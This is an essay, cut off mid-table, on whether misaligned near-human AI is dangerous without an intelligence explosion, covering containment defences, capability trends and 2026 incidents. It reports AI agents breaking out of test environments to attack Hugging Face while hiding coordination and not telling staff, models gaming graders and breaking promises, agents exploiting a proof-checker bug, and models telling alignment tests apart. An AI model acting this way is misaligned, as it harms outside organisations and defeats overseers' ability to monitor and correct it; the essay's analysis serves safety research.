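After an AI method is invented, somebody has to turn it into a product, and then organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the workers first. Safety concerns slow adoption further. Epic, a medical software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

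In 2026 the economy still largely fitted this picture. In a follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan report that the writer Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about safety, accepts that AI is affecting jobs slowly. He cites average economic growth and US unemployment below 5%. However, *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI can arrive gradually without being continuous with earlier technologies, because effects that start slowly can still become unprecedented.

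The AI industry, which matters most for self-improvement, has also adopted AI quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks. A year later, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. An AI company can use a new model to work on the next one without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it.

Slow adoption also gives little protection against attackers. A hospital may take years to introduce an AI system, while a criminal can use one against the hospital right away. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in their follow-up, where they say the risk of misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. The same reasoning applies to a misaligned AI that tries to break into other computers, because once it is running, it doesn't need the rest of the economy to adopt it.

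### Defences that do not rely on alignment

Much of the protection that Narayanan and Kapoor propose would work even if an AI had the wrong goals. Their example is a phishing email, which tricks someone into giving away a password. A marketer and a thief could ask a model for the same persuasive message, so training it to refuse harmful requests won't help much. Spam filters, secure browsers and staff training work whoever wrote the email. They expect similar defences to limit the damage from misaligned AI.

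People who hold this view borrow methods from cybersecurity and safety engineering for the AI systems that organisations run themselves. An organisation can give an AI access only to what it needs for its task, make its actions reversible, and install cut-offs that automatically stop it when something unusual happens. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can monitor more capable ones. For example, a bank could let an AI prepare payments but delay any large transfer for a day and require a separate system to check it. This wouldn't require anyone to know the AI's goals, but it would fail if the AI could change the rules or corrupt the checking system.

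Narayanan and Kapoor also think organisations will filter out badly behaved AI before giving it important work. For example, a robot that steals paperclips when told to get them as quickly as possible won't be given a more responsible job. This filtering works well for an AI that misunderstands instructions, but much less well for one that understands the test and behaves until it has more power. They call such deception an engineering problem, and point out that defenders can inspect a model's internals and use AI to detect deception by other AIs. These are advantages, but defenders still have to be able to interpret what they find.

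Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero and that further research could tell us. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements settled the matter. But a speculative risk in this sense isn't necessarily small, and they argue that nobody has a sound basis for putting a probability on catastrophe from AI. They also exclude military AI from their analysis, which leaves out some of the systems that would start with the most power.

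### Hostile AI that cannot win

A catastrophe of the kind Yudkowsky fears requires an AI that wants to defeat humanity and is able to. If AIs acquire the desire long before the ability, some will probably try and fail, perhaps because they misjudge their chances or fear that their developers are about to replace them. Even a very capable AI would have weaknesses in areas its developers never trained it for, and a plan that needed new technology might take months of experiments that people could notice.

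Each failure would make the next attempt harder. People would learn what to look for, governments would tighten the rules, and alignment research would get more money. A more capable AI would therefore face better-prepared opponents and would not necessarily be closer to winning.

The total risk from repeated takeover attempts depends on how the chance of success changes from one attempt to the next. Suppose the first hostile AI has a 1% chance of success. If people respond so well that each later attempt has half the chance of the one before, the total risk never exceeds about 2%, however many attempts there are. If AI improves faster than the defences and the chance doubles each time instead, there is about an 82% chance that at least one of the first seven attempts succeeds. The number of failed attempts is therefore a poor measure of safety unless we also know how close each one came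 to succeeding.

The argument is strongest if early attempts are obvious and do limited damage. It is weaker if an AI can wait or if its failure looks like an ordinary software fault. Developers might also correct the behaviour they noticed but leave the underlying goal in place. And if people keep building more capable systems after every failure, they will have to contain each new one too.

### From "no explosion" to "limited danger"

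Concluding that danger is limited because no explosion is coming requires the dependence claim, that misaligned AI near human level is not very dangerous without a rapid path to ASI. The best support for that claim is that an AI's chance of winning depends on its abilities compared with everyone else's. An explosion could put one AI far ahead of the rest, but without an explosion, the leader's rivals should have systems nearly as good, and defenders could use them to find weak points, watch for attacks and stop a hostile AI early. Kapoor and Narayanan think the most capable AI is at most a few months ahead of what is publicly available.

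For this to work, defenders need AI that is really on their side. They also have to put it to use before an attack, which may be harder than obtaining it. If an AI can find and exploit a fault in a day but a hospital takes three months to install the repair, the hospital is exposed for those three months even if its defenders have the same AI. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk, and they admit that government efforts to make society more resilient have been underwhelming. Their proposals could contain near-human AI, but most have not yet been carried out.

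Like Luuk, Narayanan and Kapoor argue directly that the danger is limited. The ten speakers in *Why They Disagree* who dismiss existential catastrophe because superintelligence is not near only assume that the danger is limited. Naam's estimate and Salvaggio's question are about whether AI can keep improving itself, so neither can show how much harm a misaligned AGI could do.

The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, doubts that the dispute over an intelligence explosion matters much in practice. In his introduction, he writes that AI will probably soon be far better than people at most things whether or not an explosion happens. He also questions whether an explosion is the right focus for debates about AI safety (Smith 2026, *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*).

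Thorstad doesn't infer from the lack of a rapid rise that near-human AI can be contained, either. He praises Carlsmith and others for building arguments that don't need an intelligence explosion, but says they then have to explain how an AI could come to dominate everyone when its rivals have time to compete, and why people should act now against a distant threat. The second has become easier to explain since 2024, because AGI no longer looks so distant.

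They also have to show that an AI without extraordinary powers could destroy humanity or permanently limit its future. Thorstad notes that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of that. This is a serious objection to predictions of extinction, but a much weaker one to predictions of a catastrophe that kills millions of people. Growth models can't settle whether either prediction is right, because that depends on what near-human systems can do and how well people can stop them.

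## What near-human systems have shown about the danger so far

By late 2026, companies had spent months running AI systems that beat human experts at some kinds of work, which provided some direct evidence about what such systems can do and how well people can stop them. A misaligned AI does serious harm only if it has the ability, its training has left it with a tendency to use that ability badly, and the people running it fail to contain it. The claim that the danger depends on a fast rise to superintelligence holds as long as at least one of these conditions reliably fails for AI near human level.

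### Whether "near human level" is still one level

The best systems of 2026 do some tasks extremely well but make mistakes in others that a competent researcher would avoid. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. In a more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and misjudged which information mattered. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

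AI systems tend to do better on work that a computer can check than on work that a person has to judge. According to METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that AI agents had written by early 2026 and that had passed automatic tests.

One model can be better than another at one skill but worse at a closely related one. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* compares Model 2, an internal Anthropic system that the company doesn't plan to release, with two other Anthropic models. On a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%. On Anthropic's general capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. Mythos 5 also did worse than Mythos Preview on the research test, although METR had found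 it generally stronger than an early version of Mythos Preview on software tasks.

So "near human level" no longer names one point on a scale. This affects the danger because different kinds of harm need different skills. To keep control of a data centre for a month, an AI would have to hack, plan and deceive people, and it would likely fail at whichever of these it did worst. Breaking into a poorly defended hospital network might take only hacking, in which case being bad at planning or deception wouldn't stop it. An uneven system could therefore do a lot of damage before it could take over anything. But an AGI would have fewer weak spots than today's systems, so they are only a partial test of the dependence claim.

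These systems' capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. METR couldn't put an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do, because it had too few tasks that were hard enough. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved.

### Capability: finding software flaws

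The clearest dangerous skill is finding flaws in software. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to look for them, found 10,000 critical flaws in a month, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic was searching as a defender, but the result shows that AI already has one skill a hostile system would need. The software's maintainers also have a great deal to repair, and attackers can use a flaw until the maintainers fix it.

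Skill at finding flaws doesn't show that an AI could sustain an attack once people noticed it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR thought these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without the company's permission, but couldn't make one robust. It expected this to change within months.

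### Propensity: pleasing the grader

Developers train AI partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader (which may be a program or another AI) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers hope the model learns to do the task well, but it might instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things.

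Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell them apart. The study was a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception. The researchers wrote fake articles and textbooks which stated that graders reward one style of code while OpenAI's leadership prefers another. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents that stated the reverse. The styles were two equally good ways of writing the same thing, so the model had no other strong reason to choose one. The measure is

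grader gap = how often copy A uses the style − how often copy B uses it

where copy A believes that the grader rewards the style and copy B believes that the grader rewards the alternative. The numbers in this table are invented to show how it works:

| What the model follows | Copy A uses the style | Copy B uses the style | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | 90% | 10% | +80 points |
| The developer | 10% | 90% | −80 points |
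| Neither | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more than the early ones. When the documents set other authorities against each other, such as users against developers, the gap stayed small. Training had therefore made the model more sensitive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general.

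The same thing happened in a test of honesty, where the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool it needed to finish its task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. The early version's behaviour depended on this much less.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues also tried it on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. The cheating model's grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. The gap changed much less in a second model that had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

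This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce a goal nobody intended. But o3 is now an old model, and companies add safety training before they release anything, so the effect in current products could be smaller. Trying to please the grader is also very different from seeking power. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as a model that aims for a high score in its current episode. Such a model has little reason to plan a takeover that would take years.

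More worryingly, reward-seeking makes safety tests less reliable. A model that does whatever it thinks a grader wants will tend to pass a test of good behaviour, even if it would behave badly when nobody is grading it. In November 2026, METR researchers compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests and found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a scenario looked fake. A good score on an alignment test is therefore weaker evidence of alignment than it used to be.

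### Containment: agents outside their test environments

In 2026, AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. In the largest incident, which lasted several days that summer, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents coordinated through a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the case for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

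Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking real companies was outside their task, and that most of these agents continued anyway. One reasoned that the task was impossible and that other agents were already doing it. Another refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's systems because of the ethical risks, but kept using its access. Of roughly 1,200 agents, only a handful considered telling OpenAI's staff, and none did.

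Karnofsky assumes that large numbers of AIs would act together. These agents did so without any shared plan to take power. A common interest in finishing their tasks seems to have been enough. But they were all OpenAI's, so the incident isn't evidence about whether AIs from rival companies would cooperate.

Anthropic's cases are weaker evidence of bad goals. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained access to real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left the internet accessible. Anthropic at first told Congress in a letter that this error explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, but it later walked the letter back (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

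These incidents were also rare. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of roughly one in 47,000. It then searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found nothing else as severe. But a rare fault matters more when there are millions of copies of a model. At the rate found in the first search, a million similar runs would produce about 21 incidents. Ordinary use should be safer, because these runs were hacking tests without the usual safeguards.

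Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, counts three major incidents, including one during a test run by the UK's AI Security Institute, but objects that "rogue" makes software sound too much like a person and hides the real issues. That is a reasonable warning about attributing motives to software, but it matters less for containment, because Hugging Face needed protection from those agents whatever was going on inside them.

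How long the companies took to notice matters at least as much as what the agents did. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company didn't find it until August. Other safeguards have also failed unnoticed. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging, according to The Next Web. Anthropic later found no clearly concerning misuse, but it concluded that it was more likely to have other such problems it didn't know about.

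Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that outside researchers think better controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, and that AI companies can no longer guarantee containment. METR wants independent investigators to trace each serious incident to its cause, including any training that reinforced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

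### The formal judgements

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, assesses whether the company's own models up to 15 July could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, so a model planning harm would probably give itself away. It also argues that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have escaped notice in training and testing. Anthropic expects its monitoring and other safeguards to prevent most catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment that remain.

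Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. The Next Web reports that the company raised the rating because of the recent incidents, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", and that senior staff disagreed about the change.

Mowshowitz also rates the overall risk as low but finds parts of Anthropic's argument weak. Anthropic is less worried about misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. He replies that the model might have a lot to gain in those circumstances, which could make the misalignment more dangerous. Anthropic also considers eight ways a model might cause a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or leaving hidden weaknesses in code for later models to use. Mowshowitz doubts that dealing with eight foreseen threats gives much evidence about one that nobody foresaw.

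METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but asked for no redactions. According to Mowshowitz, the reviewers questioned the method but agreed that the risk is low.

For the section on automated research, METR had much more access, including data that Anthropic hasn't published. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic itself had become less sure of its rating here because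 its best tests no longer registered improvements.

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR published its review alongside *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for that study, to avoid helping competitors. METR's agreement still deserves considerable weight, because its staff saw the evidence and were able to publish their disagreement about the threshold.

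These judgements are about particular models at a particular time. Anthropic says one limit of its own argument is that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. If that happened, a low rating for July's models would be a poor guide to the risk from the next ones.

### How much the absence of a catastrophe counts

Systems with superhuman skills have not caused a catastrophe, which is evidence for the dependence claim. This evidence is stronger the more likely a catastrophe would have been by now if the claim were false. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident in the claim and thinks a catastrophe by now would have been almost impossible if it were true. The absence of a catastrophe should raise their confidence to about 67% if they think one would have been 50% likely had the claim been false, but only to about 51% if they think it would have been 5%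 likely.

The lower figure is closer to what believers in the danger predicted. Karnofsky had in mind hundreds of millions of AIs that could do nearly everything people do, in an economy that relied on them. Today's agents have much less autonomy and mostly work on tasks that last hours or days. Companies can still switch them off without halting hospitals or armies.

A period that seems free of major incidents can also include some that nobody has discovered yet. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An early version of that model was responsible for the January break-in that Anthropic discovered in August. METR's statement was correct, because the break-in happened in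 a test rather than in public use, but nobody knew about the most relevant incident at the time.

The events of 2026 support one prediction of people who think near-human AI can be contained, which is that badly behaved systems would fail visibly while they were still too weak to do irreparable harm. The Hugging Face attack fits that description. It led to an outside investigation and prompted Anthropic to search its own records. But the next incident may not be as easy to survive. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

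The most useful future evidence that the danger depends on a fast rise to superintelligence would be a year in which companies let agents work for weeks at a time, with real money and permissions, and careful searches found no serious misconduct. It would also help if outsiders secretly planted misbehaving agents and the companies' monitors caught nearly all of them, or if developers traced an incident to its cause in training and the behaviour stayed away in later models. In cybersecurity, the most important measure is the share of known flaws that people have repaired.

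The claim would look much weaker if a group of agents kept itself running outside its developer's control for weeks after people had tried to shut it down. It would also look weaker if a model no better than people at most work caused mass casualties, or if researchers found that one model had deliberately passed a hidden goal to its successor. Cooperation against humans between agents from rival companies would be especially strong evidence against the claim, because much of the case for containment relies on using one company's AI to guard against another's.

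## Whether AI can stay near human level, and the routes beyond it

The dependence claim is about a stage at which AI can do roughly everything a capable person can but isn't yet superhuman. If AI passed through that stage in a few weeks, or skipped it, the danger of near-human AI on its own would hardly matter. Genewein and colleagues doubt that AI would stay there for long. They see four routes from AGI to ASI: training larger models, finding new methods, running AGIs in large groups, and recursive self-improvement. Developers can follow all four at once, and progress on one can speed up the others. Genewein and colleagues analyze only capability, because they assume that people will solve alignment well enough.

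One proposal places AGI and ASI on a continuous scale that measures an agent's average performance across every task a computer could simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more. An AGI matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. AIXI, an ideal agent that no real computer could run, is at the top of the scale. The human level is not a natural stopping point on this scale.

AI's skills are also uneven, so a system becomes an AGI only when its weakest important skills reach human level. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the first AGI to already be superhuman at many tasks.

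### Growth in effective compute

Faster computers let an AI read and think faster and hold more in its working memory, but they don't speed up a person's own reading or thinking. Developers can also move an AI to better hardware, copy it along with everything it has learned, and pass on what one copy learns to the rest. A company that trains an AI to do a radiologist's work can run a thousand copies that afternoon and switch most of them off at night, whereas a hospital has to train each radiologist separately. All these advantages grow with computing power, so AI could keep pulling ahead of people even if nobody designed a cleverer model.

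To estimate how fast effective compute will grow, Genewein and colleagues multiply three trends from the past decade:

| Factor | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5× | 58× |
| Spending on hardware | 2.5× | 9,500× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3× | 59,000× |
| All three together | 11.25× | 32 billion× |

They round the yearly figure down to a factor of 10, which compounds to 10¹⁰ over a decade. At that rate, people who can run one copy of an AI today could run ten billion copies in ten years, more than one for each person alive.

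Growth in spending is the least likely of these trends to last. To sustain it, a company that spends $10 billion on chips this year would have to spend about $95 trillion a year by the end of the decade, most of what the world economy now produces. Algorithmic progress is harder to measure, with estimates ranging from a factor of three to six a year, but it faces no limit as obvious. The hardware trend has lasted for six decades.

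Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if spending stopped growing, the cost of running a given AI workload would fall at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in a decade. Work that costs $1 billion today would then cost just under $1,000. That is a much smaller change than a factor of ten billion, but a household could afford work that today only a government or a giant company can pay for.

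These figures describe how much computing people could do, not how capable the resulting AI would be. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether AI's abilities would grow exponentially with exponential growth in effective compute, or only linearly.

### Larger models and new methods

Scaling up models and training data has driven most of the recent progress in AI, and it is the only route with enough history for forecasters to extrapolate. But the returns are poor. Ord told 80,000 Hours that halving a model's remaining error takes about a million times as much computing power. Each halving would take six years if effective compute grew tenfold a year, or ten years if it grew fourfold. Developers have already achieved one such halving, which came with enormous gains in what AI can do, so another might matter a great deal.

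Developers may also run out of high-quality text later this decade, and models that train repeatedly on their own output can get worse. One way around this is the method used by AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It searched for better moves than the ones it would initially have chosen, then trained on the results. This works when there is a reliable way to tell which results are better, such as the rules of a game. Code and mathematics often meet that condition, but foreign policy decisions don't.

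New methods might get past these limits. Most of today's models stop learning when training ends, and many researchers are trying to build ones that learn on the job. Genewein and colleagues treat such learning as an extension of current methods. They think it is nearly impossible to predict when a paradigm shift would come, which might be a completely new architecture or chips that work more like neurons. A new method may also show its value only at a large scale. Developers would then have to spend a lot of money on it before knowing whether it worked, using chips and software built for existing methods.

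A new method may be essential if there is an "abstraction barrier". Under this hypothesis, proposed by Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind, AI trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but text that contains only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity.

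AI has already discovered things that people hadn't, such as faster algorithms for multiplying matrices. But Genewein and colleagues count even proving new theorems as exploration within concepts that people supplied. So AI could do a great deal of superhuman work even if the barrier is real.

### When many copies count as a superintelligence

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to another chapter of his book, summarises:

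- A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and performs far better across many general fields than any system that exists now.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

An AGI could become either of the first two without getting smarter. To pass Genewein and colleagues' threshold for ASI, it would have to do more in one year than tens of thousands of experts could do in ten. If there are 50,000 experts, and each copy of an AGI is as good as one of them but thinks ten times faster, about 50,000 copies could be enough.

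If the copies think only at human speed, the developer needs more of them, and each extra copy adds less than the one before. In the AI newsletter *Import AI 475*, Clark (2026) reports Ord's estimate that ten times as many agents achieve only three to five times as much. On that estimate, finishing in a tenth of the time takes roughly 27 to 125 times as many copies, or 1.4 million to 6 million. On the 2025 figures, the computing power that trained Grok 4 could run between 190,000 and 6.3 million copies for a year, so this is possible only if each copy needs fairly little computing power.

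The calculation is generous, because Ord's estimate may not hold for millions of agents and an AGI that only matches the median person is not an expert in every field. But it shows that a developer might get from AGI to ASI by assigning more chips to the same model, with no new discovery.

If millions of copies working together count as an ASI, any AGI that is cheap enough to copy has a rapid path to ASI, and the dependence claim gives little reassurance. If only a quality superintelligence counts, the claim is more reassuring, but its defenders have to explain how people would contain all those copies.

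The dispute over the dependence claim is therefore partly about where to draw the line and partly about the factual question of whether a large group of AGIs could do everything the definition requires.

### Why more copies may not think better

A large group can do more work than one person, but it doesn't necessarily have better ideas, or recognise the best ones it has. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each of their moves over the internet. Adding people also helps less when a task is hard to divide. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact online. Someone who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one.

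Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that extra agents mainly add speed. In the experiments he reviews, adding agents gets many tasks done sooner, but the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, though he admits there is little data. Ord, by contrast, had hoped extra agents would add even less than he found, because that would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

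Large groups can do worse than small ones. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance rose and then fell as researchers added agents, while the number of tokens grew with the square of the group's size. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, fell by about 27% on tests of logic and abstract algebra when the number of agents went from one to eight. Redundant information and conflicting chains of reasoning caused the agents to make mistakes.

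Better organisation can reduce these losses. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also found diminishing returns, this time in software development, but fixing which agents interact with each other limited the coordination overhead. Mollick (2026), in *The Dot and the Swarm*, had expected that people would need to design such structures carefully, as they do for companies. He now thinks AI can learn to organise work too. If he is right, experiments on older models understate what a group of AGIs could achieve.

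Large swarms of agents have had mixed results so far. Engineers at the software company Cursor set one to build a web browser from scratch. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin) reports that it worked as a proof of concept but fell far short of polished software. OpenAI had more success with a swarm of about 10,000 agents, according to the count in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026). The swarm solved a famous problem that people had failed to solve, proving that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time. But this doesn't show that the problem needed 10,000 agents, since one agent might have solved it with more time.

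The history of science also gives some reason to doubt that adding AI scientists would greatly speed up progress. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. On those figures, the extra scientists added almost nothing to the rate of progress. Another commenter replied, much as Thorstad does, that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries, and doubted that progress would continue at today's rate if science shrank to its size in the 1700s. That is a good answer, but AI scientists would also be left with the harder discoveries.

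Many of the remaining discoveries also require experiments. Clark quotes Google DeepMind researchers who expect physical resources and testing to hold AI scientists back more than a shortage of promising ideas. A million AGIs might propose a million drugs in a day, but they would still have to wait to find out which worked in patients.

### Recursive improvement and the evaluation problem

Genewein and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could improve itself and compare each to part of human evolution. AI could write better code and designs for its successors, which corresponds to genetic change. It could produce proofs, tools and training data for later systems to learn from, as people do through culture. Groups of AIs could also specialise and use the resources they save for further improvement. People became more capable in recent history mostly through culture and cooperation,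 because genes change slowly. An AI can rewrite its own code much faster, so this kind of change may matter more for AI than genetic change did for us.

As Salvaggio argued, any such loop needs a way to tell which changes are improvements. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers. A chess program can test whether it has improved by playing its predecessor. Nobody knows of a comparable test for general ability far beyond the human level, and people would be too slow to judge every change.

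A flawed test could be worse than a slow one. In a 2026 experiment that Genewein and colleagues describe, a group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Several agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheating. By the number of problems solved, the group was doing better than ever, so training on that score would have made the agents better at cheating rather than at mathematics.

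### Whether progress could stop at the human level

Genewein and colleagues find it implausible that AI would reach human level and then stop exactly there. If there is no intelligence explosion, they think AI is more likely either to stall before AGI or to move fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of ASI, though they have little confidence in this forecast. AI would stop at human level only if several obstacles all proved insurmountable. If making models larger stopped helping, developers could look for new methods, and if that failed, they could still run more copies.

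That argument is weaker if the obstacles have the same cause. If AI relies on people both for its concepts and for judging its work, both could stop helping it improve near human level, and every copy would have the same limits. This seems the best reason to expect a plateau at that level. But AI systems would probably still get cheaper and more numerous, so the danger could grow even if each system got no smarter.

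High running costs could delay that growth. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises Ord's finding that agents can do longer and longer tasks, but that the cost may be rising even faster. The first AGIs might therefore be too expensive to run in large numbers. If a copy cost $1,000 an hour to run and the price fell fourfold each year, it would cost about $1 an hour after five years.

Like Chalmers, Genewein and colleagues allow that people could deliberately stop progress, though competition between countries might prevent this. A ban on more capable models would not stop anyone from running more copies of existing ones, so governments would also have to limit computing power to keep the total capability of AI near its present level.

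### How long each route would take

Running more copies is the quickest route. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a company could run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks if it had to install new ones. Once it had used all the chips it could get, further growth would depend on how fast the industry built more. A collective ASI could therefore follow AGI within weeks if each copy needed few chips, but might take years if the first AGI needed most of a data centre.

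Training larger models would probably take years, since even if effective compute grew tenfold a year, a thousandfold increase would take three years. Someone could find a new method next month, but it may take much longer to put to use. The transformer appeared in 2017, and developers needed several years to turn it into widely used products. Recursive self-improvement is the hardest route to predict, because it could speed up all the others or stop after a few rounds.

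A quality superintelligence would therefore probably take years to build unless recursive self-improvement turned out to be strong. A collective superintelligence might need only enough chips and a good way to organise the work. This makes it the most likely rapid path from AGI to ASI, and it doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

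## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fizzles out

Recursive self-improvement can speed up or die out, depending on two opposing effects. A better AI can do more research, but with each discovery, the remaining ones get harder to make. Progress keeps accelerating only if the first effect outweighs the second, and economists have an equation for comparing them.

### The Jones equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to explain how research improves technology:

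dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

*A* is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. In work on AI, *A* usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, or how much a system can do with a given amount of computing power. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is probably less than 1, because people who work at the same time repeat each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

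The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see if we divide both sides by *A*, which gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls as *A* rises. With a β of 1, a field that improves by 40% a year improves by only 20% a year once its technology is twice as good. Technology has kept improving anyway because the number of researchers has grown too. As Ord explains, Jones suggested that better technology had supported a larger population, which could then do more research.

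### When AI does the research

Better algorithms could do for AI research what population growth did for human research, but much faster. Suppose AIs do all the research, using a fixed amount of computing power *C*. If the algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so

L = C × A

Putting this into the Jones equation gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

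Each gain in efficiency now has two effects. It adds AI researchers, which raises the growth rate, and it uses up easy ideas, which lowers it. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if

r = λ / β

is above 1. If *r* is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate, and if *r* is below 1, growth slows down.

*r* is also the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If *r* is 1.25, doubling that total makes AI about 2.4 times as efficient. The AI workforce therefore more than doubles, so the next doubling of research takes less time. If *r* is 0.8, AI becomes only about 1.7 times as efficient, and the next doubling takes longer.

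Ord uses *r* for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 under the same condition, but the values differ, so we can't compare Ord's *r* directly with other people's.

The table shows how much the outcomes can differ. In all three cases, λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes four months.

| | β = 0.8 (r = 1.25) | β = 1 (r = 1) | β = 1.25 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
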